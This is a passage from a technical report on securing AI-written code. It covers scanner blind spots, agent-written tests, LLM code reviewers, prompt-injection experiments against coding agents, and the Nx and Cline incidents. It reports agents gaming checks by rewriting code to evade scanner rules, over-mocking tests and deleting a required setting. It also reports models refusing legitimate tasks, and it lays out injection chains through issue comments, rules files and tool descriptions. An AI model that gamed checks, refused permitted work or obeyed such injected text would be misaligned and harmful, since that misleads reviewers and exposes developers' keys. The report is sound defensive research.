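Khan then attacked 30 of the back ends by hand, with tests from OWASP's WSTG and a checklist based on the ASVS, and found 45 flaws in 22 of them. These were the back ends with the best and worst scanner results for each task, so the rate may not hold for all 75. Several registration pages let new users choose their own role, including administrator. The scanners did not flag this because a request containing `"role": "admin"` matched the application's declared format. One back end read the whole request into memory before checking the user's key, so an anonymous visitor could crash it with a 500-megabyte message. Another checked whether an order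 had already been paid but did not lock the record, so two simultaneous requests charged the customer twice.

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) also found little overlap between methods. Andročec confirmed 75 flaws in 12 small web applications written by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Static analysis alone found 28, dynamic testing alone found 24 and manual testing alone found 11. More than one method found the other 12. Only manual testing found the most severe flaw. Many of the others were minor configuration problems, and one person made all the judgements, but a team using any one method would have missed at least 35 of the 75 flaws.

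### How often scanners are right

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Semgrep found 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 52% of its alerts were correct. CodeQL found only 34%, with 67% of its alerts correct. Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, close to the 61% that reviewers judged secure, but only because its roughly 200 missed vulnerable programs were offset by roughly 200 false alarms. The reviewers looked only for the one weakness that each task targeted, so some programs they passed may have had other flaws.

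*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports that two code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, missed most of the programs that worked but were insecure. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, they flagged at most 5.6% of these programs. On BaxBench, a set of web back ends that researchers attack with real exploits, they flagged as many as 32.4% for one model. The most frequent alert on BaxBench concerned a network setting that the task required, so the scanners may have flagged some of those programs for the wrong reason.

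Scanners do much better with rules written for the flaws in question. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL ran with 41 rules, 12 of them written for specific test scenarios, and disagreed with manual inspection on only 3 of 40 programs. But a company testing a new application does not know in advance which flaws to write rules for.

The worst result for scanners comes from *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which used a mathematical solver to prove 90 flaws in generated code. Six established tools together flagged two of them. Many of the flaws were in lines such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the product should be 4,294,967,300, but a 32-bit number starts again from zero at 4,294,967,296, so the result is 4. The program reserves four bytes,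 enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers to that memory and beyond it.

Such a proof shows that a harmful value of `n` exists, but not that an attacker can get that value into the program. The solver also assumed 32-bit arithmetic, and on a 64-bit computer this product would normally fit. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the solver-based tool, so they benefit from the comparison. Their result is good evidence that common scanners do not check this arithmetic, but weaker evidence that 88 exploitable flaws went unnoticed.

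Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tried to exploit 654 Python files that both Bandit and Semgrep had passed, and succeeded with 83 (12.7%). This rate is a poor estimate for ordinary generated code, because 88% of the confirmed flaws came from one collection of deliberately risky programs. The same small model proposed the flaws and judged the exploits. Still, the exploits confirmed some types of weakness, including missing authorisation, that neither scanner reported in the entire collection.

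A clean scan is even weaker evidence if an agent has already used the scanner's alerts to revise its code. When Lunghi and colleagues used scanners to guide three models on a third set of tasks, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent check confirmed a significant security gain in only two. An agent can rewrite a line so that it no longer matches the scanner's rule but still has the flaw, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) also warns. On BaxBench, models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the alert. This made the applications unreachable, so both attacks and ordinary visits failed. Teams that pass scanner findings to an agent should check the result with a different test.

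### Why scanners miss an absent permission check

Suppose an agent adds a page to the news site where journalists can open their unpublished drafts:

```
@login_required
def show_draft(id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM drafts WHERE id = ?", [id])
```

The query has a placeholder, so it meets ASVS requirement 1.2.4, and the page turns away visitors who have not logged in. But any journalist can read a colleague's draft by changing the number in the web address. If drafts are private, the query needs another condition:

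```
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM drafts WHERE id = ? AND author = ?",
                      [id, current_user.id])
```

A visitor's input that can alter a query is dangerous in every application, so one scanner rule for SQL injection works for all of them. The first version of `show_draft` contains nothing dangerous in itself, and it would be correct on a site where journalists share their drafts. A rule could flag every query that looks up a record by number, but many alerts would be false because the application may check permissions elsewhere. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with an almost identical example about invoices.

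In one test, CodeQL and Semgrep found none of 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications, although Semgrep alone raised 6,398 alerts. These were existing applications, not generated code, but a scanner has the same difficulty with both.

An LLM can sometimes work out the missing rule by reading the rest of the application. Duarte and colleagues first asked an agent to audit each application however it liked. It found 3 of the 30 flaws, and it usually stopped early and declared itself finished. They then had agents using the same model list every address the application responds to and examine them one by one. For each address, an agent inferred who should have access and tried to describe a request that would break that rule. This method found 19 of the 30 flaws. It also produced an average of 77 reports per application. A security expert checked a sample of these reports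 and confirmed 42% of the sample.

Dynamic scanners have a related problem, because a scanner logged in as one journalist gets a normal-looking response even when it receives another journalist's draft. To catch this, the tester needs two accounts and has to know which drafts belong to each. The scanner can also test only the pages it can reach, a limit that *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) attributes to runtime methods in general.

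Scanners' difficulty in detecting authorisation flaws matters more for generated code because models are now good at avoiding textbook flaws such as SQL injection. When the company Tenzai tested five coding agents, none of the applications they built contained an exploitable SQL injection, but faulty authorisation was among the most common problems, according to SecurityWeek. As agents write fewer of the flaws that scanners detect best, a team will see fewer alerts even if its permission checks have not improved.

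### Why dependency scanners pass a new malicious package

The agent might also install `flask-article-sorter`, a package whose name it invented and an attacker registered the day before. A dependency scanner would report no problem, because the vulnerability databases have no entry for the package yet and the scanner does not read the package's code.

An entry may appear once somebody discovers the malicious code, but this will often be too late. OWASP recommends auditing every AI-generated list of dependencies before merging it. This protects well against outdated packages, but a malicious installation script will already have run while the agent was working. Checks of a package's age and publisher therefore have to come before installation.

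Dependency scanners also reported nothing for Andročec's 12 applications, because all 75 flaws that the other methods found were in the applications' own code and configuration.

### Tests written by the agent

An agent can make a faulty change pass by deleting a test or loosening what it checks. It can also use a mock, which returns a prepared answer in place of a real component. Mocks have legitimate uses, such as testing a payment page without charging a card. But if an agent tests `show_draft` with a mock database that always returns the requested draft, the test passes with either version of the query because the mock ignores the author condition.

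*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of coding agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to tests. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. Some developers have noticed this, and one project's developers use a rules file to instruct agents never to mock anything in tests. The study did not measure whether the mocks concealed faults.

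The evidence on deleted tests is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests with agent involvement more often added tests, while those written by people alone more often modified or deleted existing ones. The two groups differed negligibly in common signs of poor test design. The counts do not separate deletions made for good reasons, such as removing a feature, from attempts to hide a failure. They suggest that deleting tests is not peculiar to agents, but a single deleted permission test can still let a serious flaw through.

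Even an honest set of tests usually checks whether the software works, not whether it is secure. Sonar analysed more than 4,400 AI code submissions and found no correlation between passing unit tests and code quality or security. Sonar measured security with its own scanner, which limits the finding, but Khan's results agree. All of DeepSeek's back ends started without errors, yet they had the most flaws in each of the three kinds of test. OWASP recommends adding tests that the agent did not write, covering expired login tokens, malformed requests and simultaneous access. A test with two simultaneous payments would have caught the double charge.

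### The capacity of human and LLM reviewers

A human reviewer could notice the missing condition in `show_draft`, but agents produce code faster than people can read it carefully. According to Sonar, 38% of developers find generated code harder to review than code written by other people, and only 48% consistently check it before committing. Sonar also cites Microsoft research in which review quality fell sharply beyond about 20 files, and says agents' pull requests routinely exceed that number. Sonar sells automated checks as the remedy, but the problem of volume is plausible even without its figures.

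Khan suspects that tidy code makes reviewers less careful. A reviewer who sees that the payment code checks for an earlier payment may move on without asking what happens when two requests arrive at the same time. The thesis includes no experiment with reviewers to test this.

LLM reviewers are the obvious way to add review capacity, and the best are now useful. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models received each change and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw, and got credit only if they explained its cause. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, and GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three-quarters. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Progress has been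 quick. GPT-6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found only 55.8% under the same conditions.

The projects had merged all these changes before anyone reported the flaws, so the models found many that the original reviewers had let through. The collection excludes any flaw that a person caught before merging, so this result does not show that the models are better reviewers than people.

In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who fixed the described problem could leave the flaw in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) likewise distinguishes correctly deciding to block a change from correctly explaining what is wrong with it. Models found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws.

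Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost an estimated $0.44 and took under 90 seconds on average. Tools built for security review had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security found fewer flaws than the same model in an ordinary coding tool, while Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 percentage points more, at about ten times the cost.

Yang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, because they tested only changes with a known flaw and their repaired versions, and did not check whether the models' other warnings were justified. A reviewer that finds three-quarters of the flaws is valuable if it raises two warnings per change, but much less so if it raises 20. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws.

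LLM reviews also vary from run to run. Duarte and colleagues audited eight of their smaller applications five times each, and two of the eight known flaws turned up in only some runs. Repeating a static scan of the same code with the same rules gives the same findings. The current results support OWASP's advice against treating an AI's approval as a substitute for human review. They also support running an LLM reviewer on every change before a person looks at it.

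### Gaps in wording and gaps in method

| Weakness | What existing documents ask for | What can reveal it | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Placeholders or equivalent protection (ASVS) | Static and dynamic tests, code review | Mostly in how well teams test |
| Missing permission check | Authorisation requirements (ASVS) and tests (WSTG) | Manual tests with two accounts, guided LLM review | Method |
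| Malicious new package | Trusted sources, valid signatures and no known vulnerabilities (draft SSDF) | Checks of age and publisher before installation | Wording |
| Deleted tests and misleading mocks | Nothing specific in the ASVS, SSDF or AISVS | Comparison of the old and new tests | Wording |
| Flaw hidden in a large change | Human review, automated analysis or both (draft SSDF) | Careful review of a small enough change | Both |

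The missing permission check is the clearest case of a gap in the testing method rather than in the requirements. An auditor can already fail the news site under the current ASVS, and Khan found flaws of this kind with tests that OWASP had already published. The flaw goes unnoticed when a team or an auditor accepts a clean scanner report as proof that the requirement has been met. A rule about which evidence counts would therefore help, while another authorisation requirement would not.

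By contrast, a requirement to check packages before installation would help with the new package, but a better dependency scanner would not. Deleted tests are similar, because a build server can easily detect them but there is no formal requirement to check for them.

It is harder to judge how well the standards handle large changes. The wording of OWASP's draft appendix closes the draft SSDF's loophole on human review, but it doesn't ensure that a reviewer has time to read a change spanning 60 files.

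## Experiments on prompt injection through repository content

Researchers test whether a stranger's text can take control of a coding agent while it works by planting a malicious instruction in a project, giving the agent an ordinary task such as running the tests, and checking whether it also follows the planted instruction. Scanners and reviewers cannot show this because they examine the code the agent has already written. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Published rates for coding agents range from 0% to more than 90%, even among models from the same company, and much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tried.

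### From a comment to a command

If a stranger's comment on the news site's issue tells agents to upload the developer's access keys, a successful attack proceeds as follows:

1. The program around the model assembles the model's input. It starts with the vendor's instructions, the rules file and descriptions of the available tools, and then adds the developer's request.
2. The agent fetches the issue, and the program appends the comments to the same input.
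3. The model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The program may label the comment as outside material, but the label is also just text.
4. The model outputs a request to run a command that uploads the keys.
5. The program runs the command with the developer's permissions. To the operating system, it is an ordinary command from the developer's account.
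6. The agent returns to the sorting bug and fixes it.

The developer gets the corrected page and has little reason to be suspicious. The upload appears in the agent's command log, but these logs can be long, and few people read them after a task succeeds.

Anyone with an account can plant a malicious instruction in a public issue comment, but to poison a configuration file or a test, an attacker usually has to get a pull request merged or persuade the developer to download a malicious project. A poisoned rules file, such as AGENTS.md, affects every session and is especially hard to defend against because the agent is supposed to follow it. A vendor can train a model to disregard instructions in issue comments, but training it to disregard AGENTS.md would make it useless to the teams that write one.

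MCP tool descriptions give an attacker similar advantages because they normally enter the model's input before work begins. An instruction hidden in one tool's description can therefore influence how the agent uses its other tools, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one.

An attacker may not need to inject any instructions. *NameTrap* (2026) tested on ten LLMs and three coding agents whether variable names in existing code could steer them towards writing insecure code. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss this attack because a variable name contains no command. The attack would leave a flaw in the product, so code review and product tests might catch it.

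### Why prompts have no equivalent of the placeholder

In the news site's safe query, the placeholder stops visitor input such as `10 or 1=1` from acting as SQL. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why no such fix exists for prompts. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published it in December 2025 after noticing that many web security specialists assumed the two attacks were alike.

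A database executes instructions but only stores or compares data, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. The standard fixes for cross-site scripting and for buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites a program's memory, also enforce a distinction that the system already makes. An LLM makes no such distinction internally, because it only predicts the next token. Vendors can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or search that text for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

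David C proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. A review bot with deployment keys is one if an outsider's pull request can make it deploy the site. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for, but an LLM may misjudge that too. David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and not using an LLM at all if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

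This argument applies to current LLMs and does not prove that every future design will have the same weakness. Developers can also limit a coding agent to a fixed list of actions, like the news site's list of permitted sort columns, and ordinary code can enforce that list however persuasive the stranger's comment is.

An auditor can verify ASVS requirement 1.2.4 for each database query by checking whether it uses a placeholder, but can only measure how often a model follows injected instructions, and that rate depends on the attacks tried.

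### Attacks through rules files, configuration files and tests

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested poisoned rules files in AI code editors. The main experiment used Cursor in Auto Mode and five development scenarios, including a TypeScript application, a C++ project and a browser extension. The projects were real and open-source, some with thousands of GitHub stars. The experiment included 314 attacks in each scenario that aimed to make the editor run malicious commands. The attacks covered several categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

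Attack success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. In the TypeScript scenario, 89% of the attacks caused Cursor to run commands, though some of those commands did not achieve the attacker's goal. The models behind Cursor have changed since 2025, so these rates are out of date for the current product. The attacks also used a file that the editor was designed to follow, and instructions in an issue comment might have worked less often.

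*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) uses two measures of success for attacks in which a poisoned rules file makes an agent import a malicious package, such as `flask-article-sorter`. Under the first, an attack succeeds if the generated code imports the package. The second also requires the code to run and trigger the package's malicious behaviour.

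The second measure is closer to real harm for a package that attacks the finished application. But it could miss harm from an installation script, which will already have run even if the application later crashes. Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing when the package would attack.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned configuration and test files. The user asked the agent to prepare the development environment or run the tests, and the malicious text was in a file the task required. The table gives the results for the baseline wording of each request. A warning means the agent alerted the user.

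| Agent and model | Configuration file: attacks succeeded | Configuration file: warnings | Test file: attacks succeeded | Test file: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The success rate of attacks depended heavily on the program running the model. With GPT-5.4 in both programs, attacks through test files succeeded in about half of the runs in Codex and about an eighth in OpenCode. A vendor's figure for a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole agent.

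The low warning rates for test files are a problem for any team that relies on the agent to report suspicious text. When the injected text was in a test file, 45% of attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded, and the agent warned the user in 2.5% of runs.

The user's wording may also affect whether an attack succeeds. A terse, indirect request lowered the success rate of the configuration-file attack on Codex with GPT-5.4 from 31% to 17.5%, while a vague request with typos raised it to 37.5%. But each rate comes from only about 40 runs, and wording had no consistent effect on attacks through test files, so this evidence is too weak to base a company policy on how to phrase requests.

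### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave an early warning about such rates. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a public collection of scenarios in which an agent does office work, plans travel, sends messages or handles banking. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

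AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so attackers did not need detailed knowledge of the target environment.

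CAISI added one goal that matters to developers, although none of the four environments was a software project. It gave the agent a command line and tried to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address, and the agent often did so. The model is long out of date, but it is still true that a low success rate for known attacks can mean that a model has learned to resist those attacks and little else.

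More recent figures for coding repeat this pattern. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards. This did not mean the problem was solved, because a stronger attacker succeeded against newer models a few months later.

Anthropic published those results in the system card, or safety report, that it issued with Claude Fable 5.1. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through repeated trials. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. An earlier version of Shade had trained against older Claude models, and a newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The filter in the table checks the results of an agent's tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All four models used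 extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The ranking also changed with the attacker. Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but had the worst result of the four models against the stronger one. A buyer choosing between the two from the first results could have picked the more vulnerable model. Without the filter, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant in both tests, although it is not the most capable of the four.

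Fable 5.1's results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. Anthropic has a separate filter, meant to stop misuse of the model for hacking, that sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. By implication, attacks succeeded on roughly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. A developer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would often have had Opus 4.8's weaker protection instead.

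The same system card reports a much lower success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark, where coding attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only 0.3% of the time even when the attacker had 15 attempts. Gray Swan had selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models, but nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. Shade, by contrast, trained on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on. The Gray Swan result therefore reflects reused attacks, while the Shade result reflects a determined attacker with unusually good information.

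Across coding, tool use and work in graphical interfaces, the benchmark's overall attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports only on models not targeted in the competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting. The comparison is still not quite even, since other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards.

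Gray Swan plans to update its benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and models. It found that attacks developed on strong models tend to carry over to other models, while simple tricks that work on weak models do not. An attack developed on one leading model therefore has a reasonable chance of working on agents built with another.

Newer models have come out since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor would need to know what attacks OpenAI used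 before giving that description much weight.

### What repeated attempts change

An LLM can respond differently to the same text each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. If p is 1% and k is 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that looks low for a single attempt can therefore be unacceptable for a review bot that processes pull requests from strangers all day.

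Measured rates are usually lower than this formula predicts:

| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, earlier version of Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% (7 of 40 scenarios) |

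The first row is from CAISI's experiments and the last is from Anthropic. The figures for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

One reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of all scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, because repetition never helps in the resistant half. For a given average, such differences always reduce the share of scenarios in which repeated attacks succeed. They don't reduce the risk for a team whose own setup is easy to attack.

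An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. Shade learns this way during training. Attackers can also spread their attempts across victims. If a thousand developers download a poisoned project template, the attacker gets at least a thousand attempts, and one success may be enough to steal a valuable key.

Repetition also makes an attack easier to detect, because failed attempts leave traces, such as the same strange comment on 50 issues or a series of blocked network requests. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

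### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Vendors can train models to ignore injected instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic scenarios containing automatically generated attacks, and reports no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek describes one test of the trained model, in which the attacker repeatedly generated variants of an attack, dropped those that failed and developed the promising ones. In an email scenario, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

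That is a real improvement, but giving an agent access to deployment keys is still unsafe if a persistent attacker can hijack it more than half the time. A team can benefit from this training simply by using a more resistant model, but the results for Sonnet 5 show that the newest or most capable model is not necessarily the most resistant.

Filters that inspect incoming text can help substantially, but their effect varies by model. Against the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's filter cut the attack success rate by four-fifths for Opus 5 but only about a fifth for Sonnet 5. For Fable 5.1, the filter reduced the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. The filter makes attacks slower and easier to notice, but a patient attacker can usually still succeed.

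Simple filters that block known phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can endlessly rephrase an instruction. David C advises against relying on them or buying any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise does not expect a permanent solution.

A cautious system can also refuse legitimate work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected from GitHub hidden instructions to AI tools and replayed them offline against five models. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone. Even with the hidden text removed, Opus gave no answer in six runs and Sonnet in four, apparently because of the visible text.

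If a bot refuses to work on any issue that contains suspicious text, an outsider can disable it by adding such text to many issues. A better response is to complete the task and tell the user about the injection. Sonnet 5.5 did this in 24 runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did it in 12.

Isolation, such as a sandbox without network access, limits the damage after a model has followed an injected instruction. The protection doesn't depend on how persuasively the attacker writes, but it does require a sandbox without security flaws. An agent without network access cannot download packages or look up documentation, so teams tend to add exceptions. A site allowed for a legitimate reason can sometimes also receive stolen data.

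David C recommends a rule that came out of a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that has read a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do, such as read the public code and propose a change. It could still fix the sorting bug in a pull request, but a developer would have to merge the fix. This seems a minor inconvenience for a public project, but it would be more troublesome for an agent that reads customers' messages and has to update private records in response.

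Reviewing individual actions is the last chance to stop an attack before it does damage. A person can approve each action, or a filter can block dangerous ones automatically. Claude Code's auto mode, now its default, combines such a filter with one for incoming text, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic measured this combination in web browsing, not in coding. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 1,100 attempts with auto mode.

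The attacks in that test came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding is a good reason not to assume this zero will last. An automatic filter is still more practical than asking a person to approve every command, because many developers turn those requests off. Even developers who read each request will often get no warning from the agent that anything is wrong, judging by the low warning rates for test files.

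### From laboratory rates to real projects

Most of these experiments start with the agent reading a malicious text. In a real project, someone first has to plant the text, and the agent has to open it and have enough access to cause harm. A success rate of 57% therefore does not mean that 57% of projects or tasks will suffer an attack. The rate does not measure how often attackers try, and a team with strict isolation may suffer no damage from an attack that counts as successful in a laboratory.

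Averages also combine goals of different severity. CAISI's 57% average success rate for a single attempt covered five goals, from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious script. The script was among the most successful and most dangerous attacks. Stealing and deleting a user's files worked much less often, but a single success would do far more damage than the harmless email. Developers would learn more from separate rates for stealing keys, changing code and installing packages than from one average.

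Laboratory attackers often have advantages that real ones lack. Anthropic calls its test "deliberately permissive" because the attacker, Shade, practises on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker does not usually know a company's rules file, tools and permissions in advance. Attackers of public projects know more than most because the rules file and build settings are often publicly readable in the repository.

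*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed attacks that other people had written and planted on GitHub, so its tests are the closest of these experiments to ordinary conditions. The attacks failed against four of the five models and succeeded about one time in five against the other, a small, fast model. In some successful runs, the agent contacted the attacker's server or printed environment variables, which often contain access keys. In four others, it applied the attacker's labels to issues. The most successful texts imitated the verdict that the agent was supposed to give.

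These results suggest that the hidden instructions in that collection were much less sophisticated than Shade's, and that the strongest current models can handle them, at least for now. But small, fast models are the obvious choice for a bot that runs on every new issue because they are cheap, so the agents that read the most text from strangers may use the models least able to resist hidden instructions. Some teams also still run older models than the ones in the replays.

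A team can reduce this uncertainty by replaying known attacks against its own agent, with the model, tools and permissions it normally uses. The wide gap between Codex and OpenCode when running the same model is a good reason to do this.

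## Reported attacks and vulnerabilities in coding tools

An attacker who takes over a coding agent can do the most damage by using it to get the key that publishes a popular tool, because everyone who installs the next release then runs the attacker's code. Attackers stole such keys from two projects, Nx in August 2025 and Cline in early 2026. Later in 2026, researchers demonstrated weaknesses in the leading vendors' own agents, including some that can be exploited without prompt injection.

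### Nx: a pull request title that ran as a command

Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript projects. On 21 August 2025, its maintainers accepted a pull request that added a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically on a build server. The workflow checked the title of each new pull request by pasting it into a shell command, so an outsider could run a command by putting it in the title. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the workflow also used a trigger that gave it the project's own privileges.

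Snyk (2025), a security vendor, cites an estimate that Claude Code generated the workflow. If so, the attack began with insecure generated code in a build file. The flaw is the same as in the news site's unsafe query, except that it involves a shell instead of a database.

According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025), the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw about six hours after it appeared, and Nx reverted the workflow the next afternoon. Reverting it on the main branch was not enough because the old version was still accessible, according to the advisory in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. On 24 August, an attacker used the old version to steal the token, or access key, for publishing Nx on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The attacker published malicious versions two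 days later. They stayed up for four hours according to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), and for about five hours and 20 minutes according to Snyk.

Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes an attack in which an installation script stole GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, wallet files and secrets from `.env` files. The script uploaded them to public repositories that it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. The security firm GitGuardian detected as many as 1,346 of these repositories and 2,349 distinct secrets. The script also prompted any installed Claude, Gemini or Q command-line tool to search the disk for sensitive data, with options that turn off approval requests. The theft probably did not depend on these tools, because the script searched for many of the same files itself.

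Nx now requires manual approval for every release. It also uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a designated workflow and the project keeps no long-lived token. The most direct control would have been to pass the pull request title to the shell separately from the command, as a placeholder does with a value in an SQL query.

An application built with Nx could have met every ASVS requirement even if its developers' keys were stolen. The draft SSDF's code review task covers Nx's own workflow if an auditor counts build files as code, and OWASP's draft appendix on AI-assisted coding explicitly includes them. The standards don't require teams to wait before installing a new version of a package such as Nx. The malicious versions came from the genuine publisher's account and had no known vulnerabilities, but Janca's seven-day wait would have kept them out. Teams would have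 had to apply the wait to editor extensions too, because the attack also affected Nx's VS Code extension.

### Cline: an issue title that an agent obeyed

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude Code analysed every new issue in Cline's GitHub repository. Cline acknowledges in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and that Claude Code could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) adds that the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude Code's prompt.

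In Adnan Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command every time, though it had resisted most single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark. The difference may be due to where the text appeared. The title containing the command was inserted into the instructions from Cline's developers, and a model may be more likely to follow text there than in a comment it looks up later.

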